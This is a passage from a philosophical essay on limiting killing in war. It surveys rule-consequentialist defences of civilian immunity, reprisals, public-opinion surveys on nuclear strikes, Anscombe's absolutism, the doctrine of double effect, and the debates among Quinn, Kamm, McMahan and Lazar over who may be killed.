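In *Limiting the Killing in War*, Dill and Shue propose rules justified by their results. They first argue that attempts to treat each soldier as he deserves fail. Revisionists want permission to kill to depend on whether the target is liable to be killed, but a soldier cannot find out whether the person in the opposite trench volunteered, was deceived or had no real choice. Even when someone was at fault for joining an unjust war, the injuries of battle bear no relation to that fault. Dill and Shue ask what mistake in deciding to fight could make it fitting to come home quadriplegic.

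Rules that let only the just side fight would also fail because no court can decide in time which side that is, and most soldiers would trust their own government over a court. Both armies would claim permission to fight. Since rules of conduct cannot separate justified killing from unjustified killing, Dill and Shue want them to limit all killing as far as possible.

The rules of war can't limit the killing to zero, because armies already at war will ignore rules that make winning impossible, and rules that everyone ignores save nobody. Dill and Shue therefore permit one way of winning and prohibit the others. They take it from the St Petersburg Declaration of 1868, which banned small explosive projectiles and declared that the only legitimate object in war is to weaken the enemy's military forces. An army can sometimes win by defeating the opposing army, so attacks on civilians are not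 necessary for victory in the sense that the rule requires. Under this rule, the commander at the siege may not burn the district, however good the staff's estimates are.

Dill and Shue claim only that fighting soldiers can be enough to win, not that it is the fastest or most efficient way. This makes their rule stricter than Brandt's, which has to leave every nation the force it needs. Under Dill and Shue's rule, an army too weak to defeat the enemy's forces will lose, even if its cause is just. They reply that in almost every war at least one side loses, and that rules of conduct should give each side an opportunity to win, not an equal chance.

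The rule permits an army to kill soldiers, including conscripts who have done nothing to deserve it, and Dill and Shue admit that many of these killings are morally wrong. They prefer a rule that openly tolerates some wrongful killing to one falsely presented as allowing only the killing of people who are at fault. Because they care about rights, they are not simply adding up welfare, but they still defend the rule on the grounds that it prevents killing.

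### Building the rule into soldiers

Another speaker at West Point, the philosopher Robert Gurland, doubted that such rules would hold. He said that war, unlike a prizefight, has no referee, so the fighters must restrain themselves, and a nation facing defeat will abandon the rules. If he is right about the missing referee, a rule will save lives only when soldiers have absorbed it before they are under pressure.

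The British philosopher R. M. Hare explained how a consequentialist could want that. In *Rules of war and moral reasoning*, Hare (1972) separated general principles, which people should learn until they become part of their character, from more specific ones suited to particular cases. He later described two levels of moral thinking. People with time and information think at the critical level to work out which principles would have the best results, then live by those principles at the intuitive level without recalculating. Hare applied the same reasoning to slavery. He argued that slavery could logically maximise happiness, but that in the actual world people do better if they believe it is always wrong and resist it than if they weigh each instance.

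A lieutenant whose platoon has just taken losses outside a village should think at the intuitive level, following rules already learned, because anger and fear distort calculations of consequences. Those calculations are better made at the staff college, where instructors decide what to teach.

William Shaw applies this to civilians in *Utilitarianism and the Ethics of War* (2016). In a review of the book, Fotion quotes Shaw's view that respect for civilians' immunity should be "virtually absolute" in a soldier's moral code. Shaw argues that exceptions gradually weaken the character of even good soldiers and encourage others, who may know less, to make their own. He also thinks an army should take as much risk to spare enemy civilians as it would to spare its own.

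Shaw's reasons apply to both sides of a war. Erwin Rommel fought for an aggressor, but he refused Hitler's order to shoot prisoners. Shaw would give him credit for that, and Fotion adds that praise at the time might have encouraged other German officers to do the same.

Walzer complained in *Just and Unjust Wars* that utilitarianism "lacks creative power". In his view, utilitarians can approve existing customs of war or recommend overriding them, but their theory could never have produced them. Shaw replies that utilitarians don't have to invent the rules, because history has supplied them. They have to explain why the rules deserve support and improve them where they serve people badly, and he thinks utilitarianism offers a more coherent explanation than its rivals. This answers the complaint about invention well, since a theory can justify a rule it did not create. It doesn't answer the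 complaint about overriding the rules, and Shaw's word "virtually" leaves room for doing so.

Nathanson (2010), in *A rule-utilitarian defense of noncombatant immunity*, gives a broader reason for the ban. He notes that utilitarianism seems to support two radically different attitudes to war, and he develops the humanitarian one. Utilitarianism began with reformers such as Jeremy Bentham, who called war "mischief upon the largest scale". Anyone who sees war that way should want a rule that forbids attacking most people. In a country of 50 million with an army of 500,000, civilian immunity protects 99% of the population from deliberate attack, and soldiers can learn the rule in one sentence.

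### When the enemy stops complying

George Mavrodes, writing in 1975, also defended civilian immunity by the harm it prevents, but he gave a different account of why it binds. He compared it to an agreement among nations to settle their disputes by single combat between two champions, under which far fewer people would die. Once that agreement existed, a nation that sent in its army after its champion lost would be doing wrong. Without it, no nation would have a duty to send one champion against an invading army, and any that tried would be conquered. Mavrodes thought that the duty to spare civilians is not an independent moral rule but likewise depends on a convention, which replaces total war with something less terrible.

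Traffic rules work in a similar way. Driving on the left is not wrong in itself, but it kills people where everyone else drives on the right. So what others do affects what one ought to do. If the enemy starts burning cities, the convention may no longer exist, and the duty that depended on it may end too, although a nation could still hold back in the hope of reviving the convention.

Many people find this very hard to accept, because it makes the protection of a child in an enemy city depend on what the country's air force did last week. The law also rejects it, since Article 51 of the first Additional Protocol forbids reprisals against civilians even when the enemy has attacked civilians first.

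Some philosophers have looked for a firmer basis for the rules of war than custom. In *If You Care About a Rule, Why Weaken Its Enforcement Dimension?*, Burri (2022) discusses Yitzhak Benbaji and Daniel Statman's theory that the accepted rules of war form a morally binding contract between states. Contracts raise the same difficulty, since one party's breach often releases the other. Anyone who thinks a state must still follow the rules after its enemy breaks them has to explain why civilians, who did not break the rules themselves, should keep their protection.

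Rule-consequentialists can explain this because they ask which rule it would be best for people to accept, and that may be a rule the enemy is breaking. Brandt said that such rules can bind a nation even when others neither accept nor follow them. Nathanson (2010), in *Is noncombatant immunity a “mere” convention?*, denies that his theory makes immunity merely a useful convention, arguing that the distinction between combatants and civilians is not purely conventional. The traffic comparison supports him, because driving on the left is as safe as driving on the right, but a convention that spared armies and let them kill everyone else would be far worse than the existing one.

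The results of a reprisal still depend on how the enemy responds. Suppose the enemy has bombed one city and plans four more raids, each of which would kill 5,000 people. A reprisal would also kill 5,000. With probability *p* it stops all four raids, and if it fails, it provokes a fifth. The expected change in deaths is 5,000 + (1 − *p*) × 5,000 − *p* × 20,000, so the reprisal saves lives only if *p* is greater than 40%. The enemy can make the same calculation and call its next raid a reprisal too. A rule that lets each side answer the other's crimes with reprisals could therefore lead to more deaths than a flat ban, even if some reprisals work.

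### Does the public accept the rule?

The benefits of a rule depend on how many people accept it, and survey evidence from the United States is discouraging. In July 2015, Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino gave a representative sample of Americans an invented news story based on Truman's choice in 1945. In the story, according to Stanford News (2017), Iran attacked an American warship in the Persian Gulf and Congress declared war. The president could send troops to march on Tehran, with many American deaths, or drop a nuclear weapon on an Iranian city to try to end the war.

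Different groups read different versions, in which the attack would save 20,000 American soldiers but kill either 100,000 or 2 million Iranian civilians with a nuclear weapon, or 100,000 with conventional bombs. In both versions with 100,000 deaths, more respondents preferred the attack than the invasion, according to War on the Rocks. Almost half preferred it when the toll was 2 million. In every version, at least 59% said they would approve if the president had ordered the attack. Sagan told Washington Monthly for its article *Nuclear Testing* that the willingness to trade lives at "a 1-to-100 ratio" disturbed him.

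Sagan and Valentino concluded in *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran* that most of the public put American troops and war aims first, even if that meant killing millions of foreign civilians. These respondents were not following consequentialism either. An impartial count of deaths could favour killing 2 million Iranian civilians over an invasion that killed 20,000 American troops only if the invasion would also have killed nearly 2 million Iranians.

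In *The Stopping Power of Norms* (2020), Charli Carpenter and Alexander Montgomery re-examined the finding by repeating the question about conventional bombing of an Iranian city and varying the survey to measure the influence of law and ethics. Their results were more hopeful. Americans strongly believed that targeting civilians is wrong, and Carpenter and Montgomery thought that a majority would probably oppose such a bombing in a real crisis. Answers depended heavily on how the question was worded and whether legal or ethical considerations came up. In *Kettles of Hawks* (2022), Dill, Sagan and Valentino extended the research beyond the United States to Britain, France and Israel, and found substantial support for nuclear strikes in all four countries when the weapons offered a military advantage.

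The two sets of American results are compatible, because people can believe that killing civilians is wrong and forget it when they have to choose in a survey between their own soldiers and foreigners. If so, people are least likely to apply the rule when it matters most, and its defenders have reason to remind them of it during a war as well as before one.

None of these surveys tested soldiers under orders, whose training and fear of prosecution may restrain them more than public opinion does. Sagan and Valentino did think their findings were relevant to presidents. Stanford FSI's *U.S. public opinion on nuclear war* quotes their judgement that public opinion is unlikely to seriously constrain a president considering a nuclear strike.

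### Keeping the rule when breaking it would save lives

Even if everyone accepted the ban, a commander might know that breaking it would save 4,000 lives. Critics ask why someone who supports the ban only because it saves lives should obey it in that case.

David Barnes, an American army officer and philosopher, answers in *Jus in Bello and the Sophisticated Utilitarian* by imagining an officer who wants her life as a whole to have the best results and has therefore firmly committed herself to the rules of conduct. She sometimes follows them even when she knows that breaking them would do some good. In one of his cases, her squad has captured an insurgent who knows where a bomb is buried in a schoolyard. Torturing him would save four soldiers and ten children, but she refuses. She would break the rules only in an extreme case, and Barnes admits that there is no easy way to teach her to recognise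 one.

The invented army shows why such firmness can be justified even though it sometimes leads to a worse result. Nine of the army's atrocities were useful and nine were mistakes, but all eighteen commanders thought they were right. An officer who is willing to break the rule whenever she feels sure will break it when she is mistaken as well as when she is right.

But a philosopher can stipulate that this commander's certainty is justified and that nobody will find out. Followers of Hare can then say that breaking the rule is right. Rule-consequentialists have to call it wrong, and critics accuse them of worshipping the rule. Rule-consequentialists can reply that a reason for having a rule need not be a reason for breaking it. A football referee enforces the offside rule even when allowing the goal would make a better match, although the rule exists to make matches better. The comparison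 is weaker when enforcing the rule means that 4,000 people die, and someone who became a rule-consequentialist out of concern for people's lives may well reject the comparison.

A rule-consequentialist who adds exceptions to avoid this problem faces another. If an exception for one useful atrocity improves the ban's results, exceptions for all of them should improve the results further. The rule then becomes "never attack civilians unless it saves lives", and following it seems to lead to the same acts as judging each case separately. Hare accepted something close to this at the critical level. He held that a utilitarianism of sufficiently specific rules is equivalent in practice to an impartial form of act-utilitarianism.

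The collapse is not complete if we judge a rule by what happens when real people accept it, rather than by what would happen if they applied it perfectly. The invented army was following the rule with the exception when it lost 90,000 lives. A plain ban does better because it has no exception for officers to misapply.

A narrower exception might still be justified. Suppose only the supreme command could authorise an atrocity, and its judgement was right 95% of the time. Each authorisation would save 8,500 lives on average, before counting the effects of precedent and retaliation. If those effects caused fewer than 8,500 deaths per authorisation, rule-consequentialists should include the exception in the rules.

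They must also explain what is wrong with a massacre. It seems odd to tell survivors that shooting their families was wrong because it broke a rule whose general acceptance would have good results. Brandt had a better explanation available. He said killing is bad because it deprives the victim of the good life they might have lived. He also thought utilitarians can believe in rights, because he followed John Stuart Mill in taking a person's right to be, roughly, other people's duties toward that person. On this account, the loss of life explains why the massacre is terrible, and the rule explains why the soldiers had a duty not to carry it out, even if someone had told them it would shorten the war.

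The duty still depends on how accurately commanders judge and how other armies react. If officers judged so well, and kept their atrocities so secret, that permitting massacres saved lives over many wars, the best rule would permit them. Brandt and Nathanson could answer that real officers are nothing like that, but the families in the district would object just as strongly to a commander who never made mistakes.

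## Why some means are ruled out whatever they achieve

In 1956 Oxford University decided to give Harry Truman an honorary degree. Elizabeth Anscombe, who taught philosophy there, publicly opposed it without success. As Stuchlik explains in *Elizabeth Anscombe on Murder* (2024), she objected that Truman had authorised the mass murder of Japanese civilians. Similarly, the families in the burning district would say that even a commander who never miscalculated had no right to do this to them.

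In *Mr. Truman's Degree*, Anscombe (1956) argued that choosing to kill the innocent as a means to one's ends is always murder, and that Truman had made this choice. She did not dispute that the bombs had probably saved lives, but she blamed the Allies for helping to create the conditions in which they did, by insisting on unconditional surrender when Japan wanted to negotiate. She wrote that if people may do evil for the sake of good, "every fool can be as much of a knave as suits him". Under that rule, leaders could blunder into a position where only a massacre would help, and then plead necessity.

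Anscombe's opponents asked whether she would boil one baby to save a thousand people from some frightful disaster, or a million if a thousand were not enough. She was astonished that people argued like this. In her view, the ban on murder holds however much is at stake. She also thought it holds without anyone's agreement, unlike the Queensberry rules of boxing, so a nation is still fully bound by it when its enemy bombs cities. George Mavrodes's comparison of such bans to conventions implies that it is not.

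Anscombe was not a pacifist. Under her principle, an air force that attacks dockyards and munitions factories will certainly kill some innocent people, but it does not murder them if it takes as much care as it can. Carelessness about such deaths can turn the attack into murder. She printed a letter from a Dutch correspondent who said that the British had drowned hundreds of people by bombing the dykes of an island in Zeeland to trap some retreating German soldiers. Anscombe thought the correspondent had a point.

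Anscombe blamed pacifism for making murder easier. People who believe that all killing in war is evil, but who feel they have to fight, may conclude that they have already accepted evil and might as well set no limits on it. She compared them to a swindler who says he respects absolute honesty, explains that it would mean owning no property, and goes on swindling.

### Aiming at the right target

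Anscombe was clear about what people may not do but said less about why. Nagel, who drew heavily on her work, looked for an explanation in ordinary ideas about fighting fair. Suppose you are running for office against a dangerous demagogue and cannot win by normal methods. You discover that his wife is an alcoholic, and you could use this to blackmail him into withdrawing. The plan may be illegal and may backfire, but Nagel thought it was also wrong because you would be attacking your opponent through a weakness unrelated to his politics, which are your reason for opposing him.

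Suppose an enemy soldier is throwing grenades at your position. You can machine-gun him, which deals directly with the danger. Or you can machine-gun his wife and children, who are standing nearby, so that the shock distracts him long enough for you to capture him. Nagel called the second method "Hiroshima on a smaller scale". It wrongs the family, who threaten nobody. He thought it also fails to show the soldier the respect owed even to an enemy, because it attacks him through the people he loves.

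Nagel's principle is that hostility must be aimed at the people who provoke it and at the particular thing about them that provokes it. The principle also applies to countries. A nation at war still farms, teaches and raises children, and it is not an enemy in those respects.

A consequentialist can reply that sticking to the point does very little harm in a quarrel over a taxi fare, one of Nagel's other examples, but can lead to thousands of deaths in a war. If attacking a peripheral target is the quickest way to peace, it is not obvious why it should matter so much that the target is peripheral.

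Nagel tentatively suggested that people must be able to justify their treatment of someone to that person. A rescuer can tell someone on a sinking ship, "I have to leave you to save the others." A soldier with a bayonet can tell an enemy soldier, "It's either you or me." But Nagel thought nobody could really tell the people of Hiroshima that they had to burn to give their government an incentive to surrender.

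Utilitarians who believed the calculation would tell the victim that the act was justified because more people would live, and they would expect a reasonable victim to see this. Nagel replied that this justifies the act to the world at large, but that someone who treats another person horribly enters into a special relation with that person and may owe them a justification based on that relation. He admitted that the idea needed much more development.

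Requiring that an attack be justifiable to its victims may rule out too much. A pilot who bombs an arms factory could tell the people next door, "We had to destroy it, and we couldn't do that without killing you." They might find this no more acceptable than what Nagel imagined saying to the victims at Hiroshima. Anyone who wants to permit the factory attack but forbid bombing homes has to find a difference that the victims could recognise.

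### Two bombers and one death toll

The traditional way to separate the two attacks is double effect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* traces the idea to Thomas Aquinas, who thought that a person may kill an attacker in self-defence provided that the defender intends only to save his or her own life. In its usual Catholic form, the doctrine allows an act with a good and a bad effect on four conditions:

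1. The act is not wrong in itself.
2. The agent does not intend the bad effect.
3. The bad effect is not the means of producing the good one.
4. The good effect is important enough to compensate for the bad one.

Two pilots fight on the same side in the same war. One, the terror bomber, attacks a housing estate and kills 200 civilians so that the enemy government will fear further slaughter and give in. The other, the tactical bomber, attacks an arms factory, knowing that the blast will kill 200 civilians who live around it. Each raid shortens the war by a month. The deaths, the benefit and the certainty of both are the same in each case, but the doctrine of double effect rules out only the terror bomber's raid, because only that pilot uses the deaths as a means.

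In *Failures of Just War Theory*, Kamm describes a common test for whether a harm is intended or only foreseen. The harm is intended if the agent would have a reason to call off the act if it would not cause that harm. The terror bomber would have such a reason if the housing estate were empty, but the tactical bomber's mission would be just as useful if all the residents around the factory were away.

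Under the doctrine, a lack of intent is not enough to justify foreseen deaths. A doctor who aims only to relieve pain may give a dying patient a dose of painkiller that might hasten death, but may not treat kidney stones with a lethal dose of morphine. Similarly, the tactical bomber's raid must be important enough to justify 200 deaths, and most versions of the doctrine also require the pilot to look for a less harmful way to carry it out.

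Even so, the pair of bombers is weaker evidence for double effect than it seems. In *Double Effect and Terror Bombing*, Di Nucci argues that the standard story leaves too much about the two pilots and their worlds unspecified, so something other than their intentions could explain why we react to them differently. For example, a reader may assume that destroying a factory reliably weakens an army, while frightening a government has uncertain results. Studies of real bombing campaigns support that assumption, but a reader who relies on it is objecting to the terror bomber partly because of results. To isolate the role of intention, the story needs to stipulate that both raids are equally effective, and readers need to believe it.

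Moral judgement may also influence what we call intended. The encyclopedia's entry describes research by Joshua Knobe, which found that people are more likely to call a result intentional when they disapprove of it. If someone diverted a runaway trolley onto a workman to save a rare wildflower, many people would say that this person meant to kill the workman, but they would deny it if the trolley had been diverted to save five people. If people call a death intended because they already think the act is wrong, the intention cannot explain why they think it is wrong.

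### Twenty guerrillas in a village of a hundred

Nagel considered a harder case from the Vietnam War. The air force believes that twenty of the hundred people in a village are guerrillas. It cannot tell from the air which twenty, so it bombs the whole village and describes the civilian deaths as a regrettable side effect of attacking an armed enemy.

The same bombs and the same deaths can be described in two ways. The more obvious description is that killing the hundred was the means of killing the twenty. The pilots attacked the whole group because killing most of it would probably kill most of the guerrillas. But the air force could reply that its means was to bomb an area containing guerrillas, and that the civilians happened to be there. If the choice of description decides whether the attack is murder, commanders can choose the one that suits them.

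Nagel therefore preferred a simpler distinction between what a person does to others and what happens to them as a result of that person's actions. Someone who gives the only dose of a medicine to one of two patients does not kill the other, but pilots who bomb a village plainly kill the people in it. The distinction is convincing for the village but much less helpful for the tactical bomber, who also seems to kill the people around the factory and whom Nagel did not want to condemn automatically. Anscombe would have called the attack on the village murder. She argued that attackers who can reach what they want to destroy only by targeting something that includes large numbers of innocent people cannot call those people's deaths accidental.

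Even the terror bomber can use this kind of evasion. Jonathan Bennett pointed out that the pilot's plan only requires the residents to seem dead until the enemy surrenders. It would work just as well if they all came back to life afterward. So the pilot could truthfully say, "I intended them to seem dead and only foresaw that they would die."

Almost everyone thinks this excuse is absurd, but it is hard to say why. Fischer, Ravizza and Copp (1993), in *Quinn on Double Effect*, discuss a similar example from Philippa Foot. A fat man is stuck in the mouth of a cave that is filling with water, and the people trapped behind him have a stick of dynamite. If they blow him up, they can hardly claim that they intended only to break him into small pieces, not to kill him. Foot thought that defenders of double effect should count anything very close to what a person aims at as part of the aim, but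 admitted that they would struggle to say how close it has to be.

McMahan (1994), in *Revising the Doctrine of Double Effect*, shows that this repair also creates a problem. Suppose you can stop someone from killing you only by using a flamethrower at close range. Followers of Aquinas say that you may intend only to disable the attacker, while knowing that the flames will kill him. But killing the attacker is as close to disabling him as killing the residents is to making them look dead. If closeness makes the terror bomber's killings intentional, it seems to make the defender's killing intentional too, and Aquinas's defence of killing in self-defence no longer works. Philosophers have proposed many ways of distinguishing intended harm from merely foreseen harm, but none has won general acceptance.

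### Using people and removing threats

In *Actions, intentions, and consequences*, Quinn (1989) asked whether the agent deliberately involves people in something in order to gain by their involvement. This avoided the question of whether the terror bomber intends anyone's death. Quinn called it direct agency when the involvement harms those people, and indirect agency when the harm comes in some other way. He thought direct agency needs a stronger justification than indirect agency that does equal harm.

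The terror bomber means the bombs to hit the residents, since the plan depends on it. The bombs kill them, so Bennett's excuse fails even if the pilot never strictly intended any deaths. The tactical bomber's plan does not involve the neighbours, who are harmed because they live near the target.

Quinn's explanation of why this matters is broadly Kantian. He argues that terror bombers presume that other people are available for their purposes, which insults the victims as well as harming them. Reibetanz (1998), in *A Problem for the Doctrine of Double Effect*, points out that a careless version of this explanation would also condemn benefiting people as a means. A general who gives a starving town bread to win its support uses the townspeople, but they have little to complain about. The objection must therefore be to using people in ways that harm them and that they have not accepted.

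The idea also helps explain why killing soldiers is different from killing civilians. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on war, soldiers usually kill enemy soldiers eliminatively, to solve a problem that those soldiers pose. People who attack civilians usually kill them opportunistically, to gain something they could not have gained without those civilians. You would have been safe if the man with the grenades had never existed, but without his family you would still have been in danger and would have lost only a way of distracting him.

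Tadros prefers to call the second kind of killing manipulative, because the main objection is that the attacker uses the victims, whether or not their presence creates a new opportunity. This distinction does not perfectly match the one between soldiers and civilians. A general may kill a hundred soldiers as a message to a government that the war is not worth continuing. The entry accepts this but replies that the soldiers who do the killing are mostly trying to stop the people in front of them.

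Critics have found many cases where Quinn's test gives the wrong answer. In one of McMahan's cases, you ask your rich uncle to go out in the rain and roll up your car windows, and he is killed by lightning, a one-in-a-million accident. You deliberately involved him in something useful to you, and he died as a result, but you did nothing seriously wrong. Quinn limited his principle to acts that would violate someone's rights anyway, and asking a small favour does not. Now suppose you sent your uncle out hoping that lightning would kill him, because you wanted to inherit his money. That seems much worse, but you have still only asked him a favour, so Quinn's limited principle does not rule it out.

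Fischer and his co-authors found a case that the limit does not exclude. Jack wants to ask Mary out in the library without Sam watching, so he lies to Sam about some music at a coffeehouse. On the way there, a drunk driver kills Sam. Jack violated a minor right and involved Sam in a plan that led to his death, yet nobody would compare him to a terror bomber. Quinn could require that the harm come from the same feature of the victim's involvement that served the agent's purpose. This would clear Jack, because Sam's absence from the library served his purpose, but the drive to the coffeehouse killed Sam. It would also clear the terror bomber, whose purpose was served by the residents seeming dead, although what harmed them was being killed, so the stricter requirement brings back the problem of closeness.

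Kamm discusses a better version, which applies only when the agent foresees that involving people will harm them. It excludes Jack, who had no idea that Sam would die, but still covers the terror bomber, who knew that the bombs would harm people. It does not settle the case of the village, because the pilots gain nothing from the presence of the eighty civilians and would be glad if they were gone. If that attack is as bad as Nagel thought, some killings that do not use people can be about as bad as killings that do.

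### The bombardier who hopes that children will die

Kamm thinks that all these repairs make the same mistake, because they judge an act by the agent's state of mind. She borrows a case from the philosopher Judith Thomson. An air force is about to bomb an arms factory, and everyone agrees that the raid is proportionate, though it will kill some children nearby. The only available bombardier has always wanted to kill children and took the job for that reason. If intentions decide whether an act is permissible, the air force must wait for a bombardier with better motives, even though the same bombs would fall on the same factory. Kamm thinks the air force may go ahead with the bombardier it has.

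Looking at the generals' intentions instead of the bombardier's does not help. Kamm imagines a "Baby Killer Nation" that fights only when its cause is just and the fighting will kill some children, because it really wants to kill children. Its motives are monstrous, but she sees no reason to forbid it from pursuing its just causes.

Kamm argues that how an act brings about its good result is usually what matters. Destroying the factory would help to win the war even if no child died, whereas bombing the housing estate helps only because people die. It does not matter which result the pilot hopes for, or even which one ends the war. Suppose the enemy surrenders after the factory raid because the children's deaths horrify it, and not because it is short of weapons. Kamm holds that the raid was still permissible if the loss of the factory would have been enough to justify it.

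This refutes the idea that a pilot's private hatred makes a lawful raid wrong, but intention can still matter in planning. A bombardier who wants to kill children has a reason to attack during school hours and to choose a bigger bomb than destroying the factory requires. The encyclopedia's entry on double effect suggests a roughly similar reading of Aquinas, in which people must not let the aim of killing guide their efforts because it would make them more vicious than their defence requires. Kamm can reply that the extra deaths would make the raid wrong whatever the bombardier intended. But an army cannot write orders for every detail of a raid, so it has good reason to care what its officers are trying to achieve.

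### Who counts as innocent?

Anscombe and Nagel both ban killing the innocent, and by "innocent" they mean harmless, not blameless. Nagel compares a wicked hairdresser in an enemy city, who supports everything his government does, with a reluctant conscript who is driving a tank toward you but bears you no ill will. The ban protects the hairdresser but not the conscript. Soldiers who surrender become harmless and regain their protection. Anscombe explains that soldiers asleep in camp do not, because what people are doing can mean their role as well as their actions at that moment.

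The difficult cases are civilians who supply the army. Nagel asked whether they contribute to the threat soldiers pose or only to the soldiers' existence as human beings. Someone who drives a munitions truck contributes to the threat, while a farmer whose wheat feeds the army supplies something soldiers would need even if they weren't fighting. Nagel acknowledged that soldiers also need food to fight, and a critic might say that an army could lose a battle for lack of food as surely as for lack of shells.

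Revisionists make the deeper objection that people do not lose their right to life just by being dangerous, because they may have a right to pose the danger (McMahan 2013, *War Crimes and Immoral Action in War*). Kurdish fighters who were trying to rescue Yazidis from genocide threatened the lives of the militants in their way, but it is very hard to believe that this gave the militants a right to shoot them.

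McMahan thinks that people become liable to attack when they are morally responsible for a threat of serious and wrongful harm, even if someone else would carry it out. He believes it would have been permissible to kill a physicist in Nazi Germany to prevent him from making a discovery that would have given Hitler an atomic bomb, even if the physicist never touched a weapon. Kamm goes further in one respect, because she would allow an army fighting a just war to kill the enemy's retired leaders, who had unjustly started it, in order to frighten the enemy into surrendering. These leaders no longer threaten anyone, but she thinks that people who have acted unjustly enough may be used to save their victims.

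If responsibility makes people liable, far too many people may be liable. In modern industrial countries, as much as a quarter of the population may work in war-related industries, and many more pay taxes or vote for the government. In widely cited research, S. L. A. Marshall estimated that only 15 to 25% of Allied soldiers in the Second World War fired their weapons when they could have. A frightened conscript who never fires may contribute less to an unjust war than an engineer who improves a bomb sight.

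Seth Lazar, who wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on war, describes a "responsibility dilemma" about how much responsibility it takes to lose one's right to life. If it takes a lot, most civilians keep that right, but so do many soldiers. This leads to pacifism, because an army can hardly fight without killing people it has no right to kill. If a little responsibility is enough, the army may kill the soldiers but also many of the civilians, which leads to something like total war.

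McMahan replies that civilians are almost always less responsible than soldiers, and that attacking them is seldom permissible in practice. Lazar objects that this exaggerates what soldiers have done and plays down what civilians have done. McMahan's theory makes the problem worse, because it lets an unavoidable harm fall on whoever is most responsible for the situation. If killing a taxpayer were the only way to save someone wholly innocent, even slight responsibility could be enough to make the killing permissible.

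### Several reasons to spare civilians

Lazar avoids the dilemma by no longer looking for a single property that all civilians have and all soldiers lack. He accepts that many soldiers on the unjust side have done too little to lose their right to life. Killing them still wrongs them, but a valuable enough goal may justify it as a lesser evil. He then has to show that killing innocent civilians is worse than killing innocent soldiers, so that the same goal does not also justify killing civilians. He gives four main reasons.

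The first is that attacks on civilians are usually unnecessary, and killing people for nothing expresses contempt for them. This is the least reliable of the four. According to a review of Lazar's *Sparing Civilians* in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews*, Lazar accepts that such attacks have sometimes worked. In the Second Boer War, the British persuaded Boer guerrillas to stop fighting by making their families suffer.

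The second is that people who attack civilians usually do so opportunistically, as terror bombers do. The third is that, as Lazar (2015) argues, killing an innocent person is worse the more reason the killer had to believe the person was innocent. Suppose a soldier could reasonably think there was a 50% chance that the man in the opposite trench had done nothing to make himself liable to be killed, and a 98% chance that the same was true of a woman in the street. If both turn out to be innocent, killing the woman was worse, because the soldier took a much greater risk of killing someone who had a right to live.

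The fourth reason is that civilians are more vulnerable than soldiers and less able to defend themselves. Soldiers can be helpless too, as when American aircraft destroyed columns of Iraqi vehicles on the "Highway of Death" in 1991. Lazar thinks their helplessness makes killing them harder to justify, as this reasoning implies.

Soldiers also invite attacks on themselves in a limited way. They wear uniforms and carry their weapons openly, partly to draw fire away from civilians. In effect, they tell the enemy that it ought to stop fighting, but that if it won't, it should fight them. Lazar does not think soldiers give up their right to life by doing this, but they do give the enemy a reason to shoot at them rather than at the people they protect.

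Each of these reasons has exceptions, and Lazar relies on them usually occurring together. In the case of the burning district, the fire might be necessary for a quick surrender, so the first reason may not apply. The other three apply in full, because the commander uses the residents, knows almost all of them are innocent, and attacks people who cannot fight back. These three reasons make the fire much worse than killing 2,000 soldiers, but they do not show that it is worse than the lawful siege, which would kill 3,000 civilians as well as 3,000 soldiers.

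### One murder to prevent three

Suppose an enemy officer will shoot three hostages unless a commander shoots one of his own prisoners. If murder is as bad as absolutists say, three murders must be worse than one, and it seems strange to let three happen out of respect for the rule against murder. Nagel admitted that absolutism is paradoxical, because it can require someone to refuse the lesser of two evils.

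Nagel argued that absolutism requires people to avoid murder, not to prevent it at any cost. Otherwise anyone could justify ten thousand murders by preventing a hundred thousand. People can always obey a ban on murder, because they can always refrain from it. He also pointed out that an absolute ban on bringing about an innocent person's death would be incoherent. When a lifeboat is too small for everyone, some innocent people will die whatever anyone does, so the ban would forbid every choice.

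Critics often say that absolutists care more about keeping their own hands clean than about other people's lives, and ask why a president's conscience should matter more than the lives of thousands of soldiers. Nagel thought this objection was confused in two ways. First, murder makes people's hands dirty only because it is already wrong, so the wish for clean hands cannot be what makes it wrong. Second, if killing the prisoner were the right thing to do, the commander would keep his integrity by doing it. Under every moral theory, people should do what is right, so in that sense utilitarians are just as concerned with clean hands.

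Another case shows that absolutists need not be trying to minimize their own wrongdoing. Suppose the commander has already had bombs planted that will kill three civilians tomorrow, and now regrets it. The only way to stop the bombs is to kill a fourth civilian today. Someone who wanted to commit as few murders as possible would kill the fourth. Nagel's principle forbids this no matter who planted the bombs, because the fourth civilian has done nothing to make the killing appropriate.

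This answers the charge of selfishness, but the three hostages still die. Absolutists can add that the rule gives the hostages, like the prisoner, the status of people who may not be killed to save others. If the commander may shoot one person whenever that prevents three murders, then anyone, including the hostages, may be used this way when it would save enough people. Quinn's objection to treating people as available for use supports this idea. But the hostages might not care much about a status that leads to their deaths. They could reasonably prefer a much better chance of living, even if it made them slightly more available for use.

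The refusal is hardest to defend when the victim has nothing to lose. Suppose the officer will shoot all three hostages unless the commander shoots one of them. Kamm argues that killing someone as a means can be permissible if it leaves that person no worse off and benefits others. She applies this even to people whom someone else is about to murder. During the Second World War, the Allies received requests to bomb the trains carrying people to the Nazi extermination camps. Kamm thinks killing the passengers would have been permissible if they were certain to be murdered soon and killing them would have saved others. Anscombe's principle rules this out. Nagel's test of what one could say to the victim seems to support Kamm's view, because the commander could tell the hostage, "You will die whatever I do, but this way the other two will live."

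### How much weight can intention bear?

Just war theory almost completely bans intended attacks on civilians, but it allows armies to kill many civilians as a side effect. Suppose the only difference between the two is that an intended civilian death is *k* times as bad as a foreseen but unintended one. If destroying the garrison's ammunition store justifies 30 foreseen deaths, it should also justify 30/*k* intended deaths when deliberate killing would achieve the same result. A rule against deliberately killing even one resident therefore requires *k* to be more than 30.

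For an operation important enough to justify 3,000 foreseen deaths, *k* would have to exceed 3,000. The required value rises with the stakes, so no fixed value of *k* can support both the ban and the permission.

Lazar doubts that the difference is anything like this large. He thinks that people who intend harm show their victims a worse kind of disrespect, but that some unintended killings, by people who are grossly negligent or don't care whether their victims live, are nearly as bad as intended ones. Quinn's version of double effect has a similar implication, since it requires a stronger justification for direct agency but does not rule it out. Kamm points out that on such a view it could be wrong to kill a million people as a side effect when terror-bombing a few hundred others would achieve the same goal.

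Absolutists can refuse to put any number on *k*. In their view, the ban on murder limits what people may weigh, so it has no weight of its own. This is consistent, but it means that whether the commander needs the residents' deaths or only expects them can matter more than any difference in the number of people killed. The case of the village of a hundred shows how hard it can be to tell which is true.

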